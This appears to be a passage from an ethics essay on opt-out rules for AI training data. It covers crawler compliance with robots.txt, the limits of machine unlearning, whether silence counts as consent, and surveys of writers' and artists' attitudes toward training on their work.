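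But their averages understate how often crawlers that collect AI training data comply. These crawlers obeyed the full ban in 77% of their requests. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot always followed it, while ByteDance's Bytespider almost never did. Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own websites and also found that most large AI companies followed the file and that Bytespider didn't.

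A website owner can go further and use a service such as Cloudflare to block crawlers. Liu and colleagues found that this gives stronger protection but can't stop Google from training on a site, because Google has no separate training crawler to block. Google instead lets owners opt out of training through an entry in robots.txt, which they have to trust Google to respect.

A company whose own crawlers obey every opt-out can also train on data that others have collected. Hutiri and colleagues cite researchers who found that CommonPool, a large public collection of images and text, contains hundreds of millions of items with copyright notices or instructions not to scrape. For the best-known American developers, then, opt-outs are weak mostly for reasons other than crawlers ignoring robots.txt files. The owner may not have known about the file, somebody else may have posted the work, or the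 work may have been copied before the owner opted out.

### What withdrawal can undo

If someone objects after a model has trained on her work, the developer can delete the work from its collection so that the next model doesn't train on it, and can filter the current model's output. Neither step changes the weights. According to *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, when a European sends a deletion request, the company erases only the personal data she gave it while using its product, because models contain no copies of their training data. That reason is wrong for memorized passages, but a company can't simply look up her work in the weights and erase it.

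The sure way to remove a work's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that work. Dai and Gifford could avoid retraining by switching off parts of their image generators, but developers don't usually build large language models from parts that can be switched off.

Researchers have therefore tried machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on a given text. A simple method runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights so that the model assigns a lower probability to each next word of the text. But the model uses the same weights for other tasks, so changing them can make it worse at those tasks.

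In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues used a set of tests called MUSE to evaluate eight such methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced the models' ability to reproduce the texts word for word and to answer questions about them, to varying degrees. They often damaged the models' general abilities too, and worked poorly for large removals or successive requests. With all but one method, it was still possible to tell from the models' responses to the removed texts that they had been trained on them.

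Some of this forgetting is also easy to reverse. In another 2024 test, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues took models that had undergone unlearning and rounded their weights, a routine way to save memory. When the unlearning method was designed to protect a model's other abilities, the models had kept on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget. After rounding, they kept 83%, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased the changes. Similarly, in the experiments on GPT-4o, further training brought back books that the model had seemed not to contain.

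Stopping a model from reciting a chapter is easier than removing what it learned from the chapter. The developer knows exactly which words to look for in the output, and a filter can catch what unlearning misses. What the model learned can't be found by searching for particular words. To check that it was gone, the developer would need a second model trained without the chapter, and could use that model instead of unlearning.

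The removal experiments suggest that for many people there may be little to remove. But this would not satisfy someone who simply didn't want to take part, because she would already have taken part by then.

People can consent to something irreversible. A volunteer in a vaccine trial knows before the injection that she can leave later but can't undo the vaccination. Under an opt-out rule, however, a person may hear about the training only when it is too late to refuse. The harder a step is to reverse, the less a developer can infer from someone's failure to object beforehand.

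### Whether silence is consent

Silence is sometimes consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a board meeting at which the chairman announces a new time for the next meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed, because they all heard the question, understood what silence would mean, and could have objected in a few words with almost no downside.

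Most people whose data goes into models are never asked for consent. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Someone who wrote about her illness on a forum doesn't control the forum's robots.txt, and if her sister wrote the post, she may not know the post exists.

Refusing can also take technical knowledge. Of the 203 artists in the survey, 38 had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, but 27 of those had not used it there, most often because they didn't know how. Only 11 artists, or about 5%, had refused in this way. More than 97% said they would like a tool that blocks crawlers from their sites, so taking the other 192 artists' silence as agreement would have been wrong in nearly every case.

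Many artists couldn't have used robots.txt even if they had known how. More than three quarters of the 1,182 artists' websites ran on one of eight hosting services, and customers could edit the file only on the paid version of one of these. Squarespace offered its switch. On the others, artists had to accept the company's choice or move to another host.

Refusing AI training harms some people more than others. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare describes small sites as having to choose between allowing AI training and losing their visibility, a serious loss for people whose income depends on being found. Separate names for training and search crawlers have reduced this problem, and 15 of the 569 start-ups that Mehri and colleagues examined blocked a training crawler without blocking AI search crawlers. The European code of practice also encourages companies that run search engines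 not to let a refusal of training harm a site's place in search results. But an artist whose customers are all on Instagram may be able to refuse only by leaving those customers behind.

The start-ups' silence comes closest to agreement. They are software companies, so they can be expected to know what robots.txt is, and their websites exist to attract attention. Of the 569, 467 don't mention any AI crawler, and it is reasonable to guess that most of them don't mind, but that guess is not the same as their permission.

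I don't think silence under present opt-out rules is consent, except perhaps for a small group of well-informed website owners. That doesn't make the rules wrong. If nobody has a claim against a model learning from her work, there is nothing to waive, and the chance to opt out is a favour. According to Rendle and colleagues, however, a draft report by the US Copyright Office in May 2025 found opt-out inconsistent with the principle that using someone's intellectual property requires consent. That principle rules out opt-out only if training is a use that needs permission, which developers deny.

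If people do have a claim, an opt-out rule overrides it for everyone who doesn't hear about the rule, so the rule needs a justification other than their consent. One possible justification, suggested by Lawenda's figures but not among O'Neil's two reasons for not asking, is that most people would never answer. An opt-in rule would probably leave out many people who would have been happy to take part, just as an opt-out rule includes many who would have objected. Losing the willing participants would hurt the developer and its users. That may justify asking less of the developer, but the people who didn't answer still haven't consented.

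Platforms' automatic refusals don't reflect a decision by the shopkeeper either. Lawenda calls this delegated consent and notes that it is legally open whether a default counts as the rightholder's own decision. Morally, though, a default refusal differs from a default permission, because consent requires an act by the person concerned. The line Shoptet adds to a shop's file may misrepresent what the shopkeeper wants, but it correctly reflects that he hasn't agreed. If he has never looked at a file that lets every crawler in, the file is no evidence that he has agreed.

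Automatic refusals still have drawbacks. One company's default can determine how much text in a small language is available for training, or exclude a shop whose owner would have liked to be included. Automatic refusal also gives platforms a power much like the one website owners have under McIntyre's gallery argument. A platform that can refuse for its customers can also accept for them, and may do so if a developer pays it.

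### What writers and artists say

Surveys can reach some of the people who never respond to opt-out schemes. Most respondents want developers to get permission before using their data. Over 79% of the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey expected AI art to affect their job security at least moderately. Those who wanted to block crawlers most often said that they wanted to protect their work, had not consented to its collection, or had not been paid. Many had little faith in robots.txt, which one called "a polite notice on a website", but 47% of all the artists had adopted it or were interested in doing so.

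*Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) studied queer and disabled fiction writers, who all agreed that nobody should train on copyrighted creative work without consent and compensation. Juniper Lovato and colleagues surveyed 459 artists, most of whom thought developers should disclose which art they train on and that a model's makers shouldn't own its output. For *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (2025), Gero, Desai and colleagues interviewed 33 writers with varied opinions of AI and found them more concerned about imbalances of power than about the technology itself.

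The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports a survey of 258 published novelists and 74 other people in the book world. Of all respondents, 86% preferred a rule requiring developers to get permission before using a work. Among the novelists, 97% felt "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels. That answer is about a model's output, and a novelist could give it without having any view on whether the training needed her permission.

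None of these groups is a random sample. Liu and colleagues found their artists through professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on, which tends to reach people who are already worried. The British consultation had the same weakness on a larger scale, because anyone could answer and people with something to lose were the most likely to do so. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* cites a poll of the American public in which large majorities wanted AI companies to pay the people who create training data, and notes that the group behind the poll campaigns on the dangers of AI.

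The notices that novelists print in their books are a different kind of evidence, because no researcher prompted them. *Don't train your model on my novel* examined recent fiction on Amazon's Canadian bestseller and new-release lists and found a refusal of AI training in 29 of 187 bestsellers (15%) and 13 of 77 new releases (17%). Refusals were about as common in books from traditional publishers, which usually write the notice themselves, as in self-published ones. The absence of a notice may mean that the author doesn't mind AI training, that nobody thought to add one, or that the publisher has a standard page.

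### Copying and learning in the same question

A survey could help test the defence of training if it asked separately about a model that repeats a person's work and one that only learns from it. The figures above don't separate the two. An artist who says she wants to keep crawlers out may be thinking of copies of her pictures, imitations of her style, competition for her commissions, or all three.

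The novelists' notices are a little more informative. Copyright pages forbade unauthorized reproduction long before language models existed, and these authors have added terms about AI. Mila Finelli's *Empire of Temptation* includes the words "nor may it be used to train AI", with no exception for a model that can't recite the book. A notice in a children's book by Dav Pilkey lists training alongside reproducing and transmitting as something that needs the publisher's written permission. This suggests that some authors and publishers see training as a separate act and want to control it regardless of what the model can repeat. But other notices don't clearly separate training from reproduction. The one in Shannon Mae's *How to Hack a Hellhound* doesn't allow AI programs to "reproduce, remix, summarize, or otherwise replicate" the book, which mostly concerns a model's output. We can't tell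 from these notices whether an author would drop her objection if she knew that a model had kept none of her sentences.

Opt-out formats don't distinguish between learning from data and reproducing it. Some newer ones let a website owner accept training but refuse the use of her pages in a chatbot's answers, or the reverse. None of the common ones lets her allow a model to learn from her work only if it can't recite it, and a developer couldn't promise her that before training anyway.

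A better survey would divide its respondents at random. One group would read that a model had trained on their work and could repeat long passages. Another would read that the model had trained on their work but that extensive tests had recovered none of it. A third might read that the developer had copied their work into a collection and then deleted it without training on it. All would then say whether the developer should have asked them first. If far fewer people in the second group than in the first said yes, that would show that the difference between reproducing and learning matters to them. If the answers were similar, developers could no longer suggest that creators object to training only because they misunderstand it.

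Neither result would show whether the developer wronged anyone. If 97% of novelists wanted a right to approve reviews of their books, they still wouldn't have one, because reviewers have their own claims and readers gain from honest reviews. If most people in a town thought it fine to store patients' tissue without asking, a patient who objected might still have a right to refuse. Opinions are evidence about people's interests, but we need a moral argument to determine which interests give rise to claims.

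Surveys matter more to some arguments than to others. Goetze's argument depends on what artists thought they were permitting when they posted their work, and a survey can find that out. A survey can also show that a developer had reason to expect objections and went ahead anyway, which makes it harder for the developer to claim it assumed people wouldn't mind. Lawmakers can use surveys to find out how many people have heard of an opt-out scheme, which they need to know to judge whether it would be usable.

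But nobody can consent through a survey that other people answered. If a poll of the private person's forum found that 95% of members were content for a developer to train on their posts, she might still be one of the other 5%.
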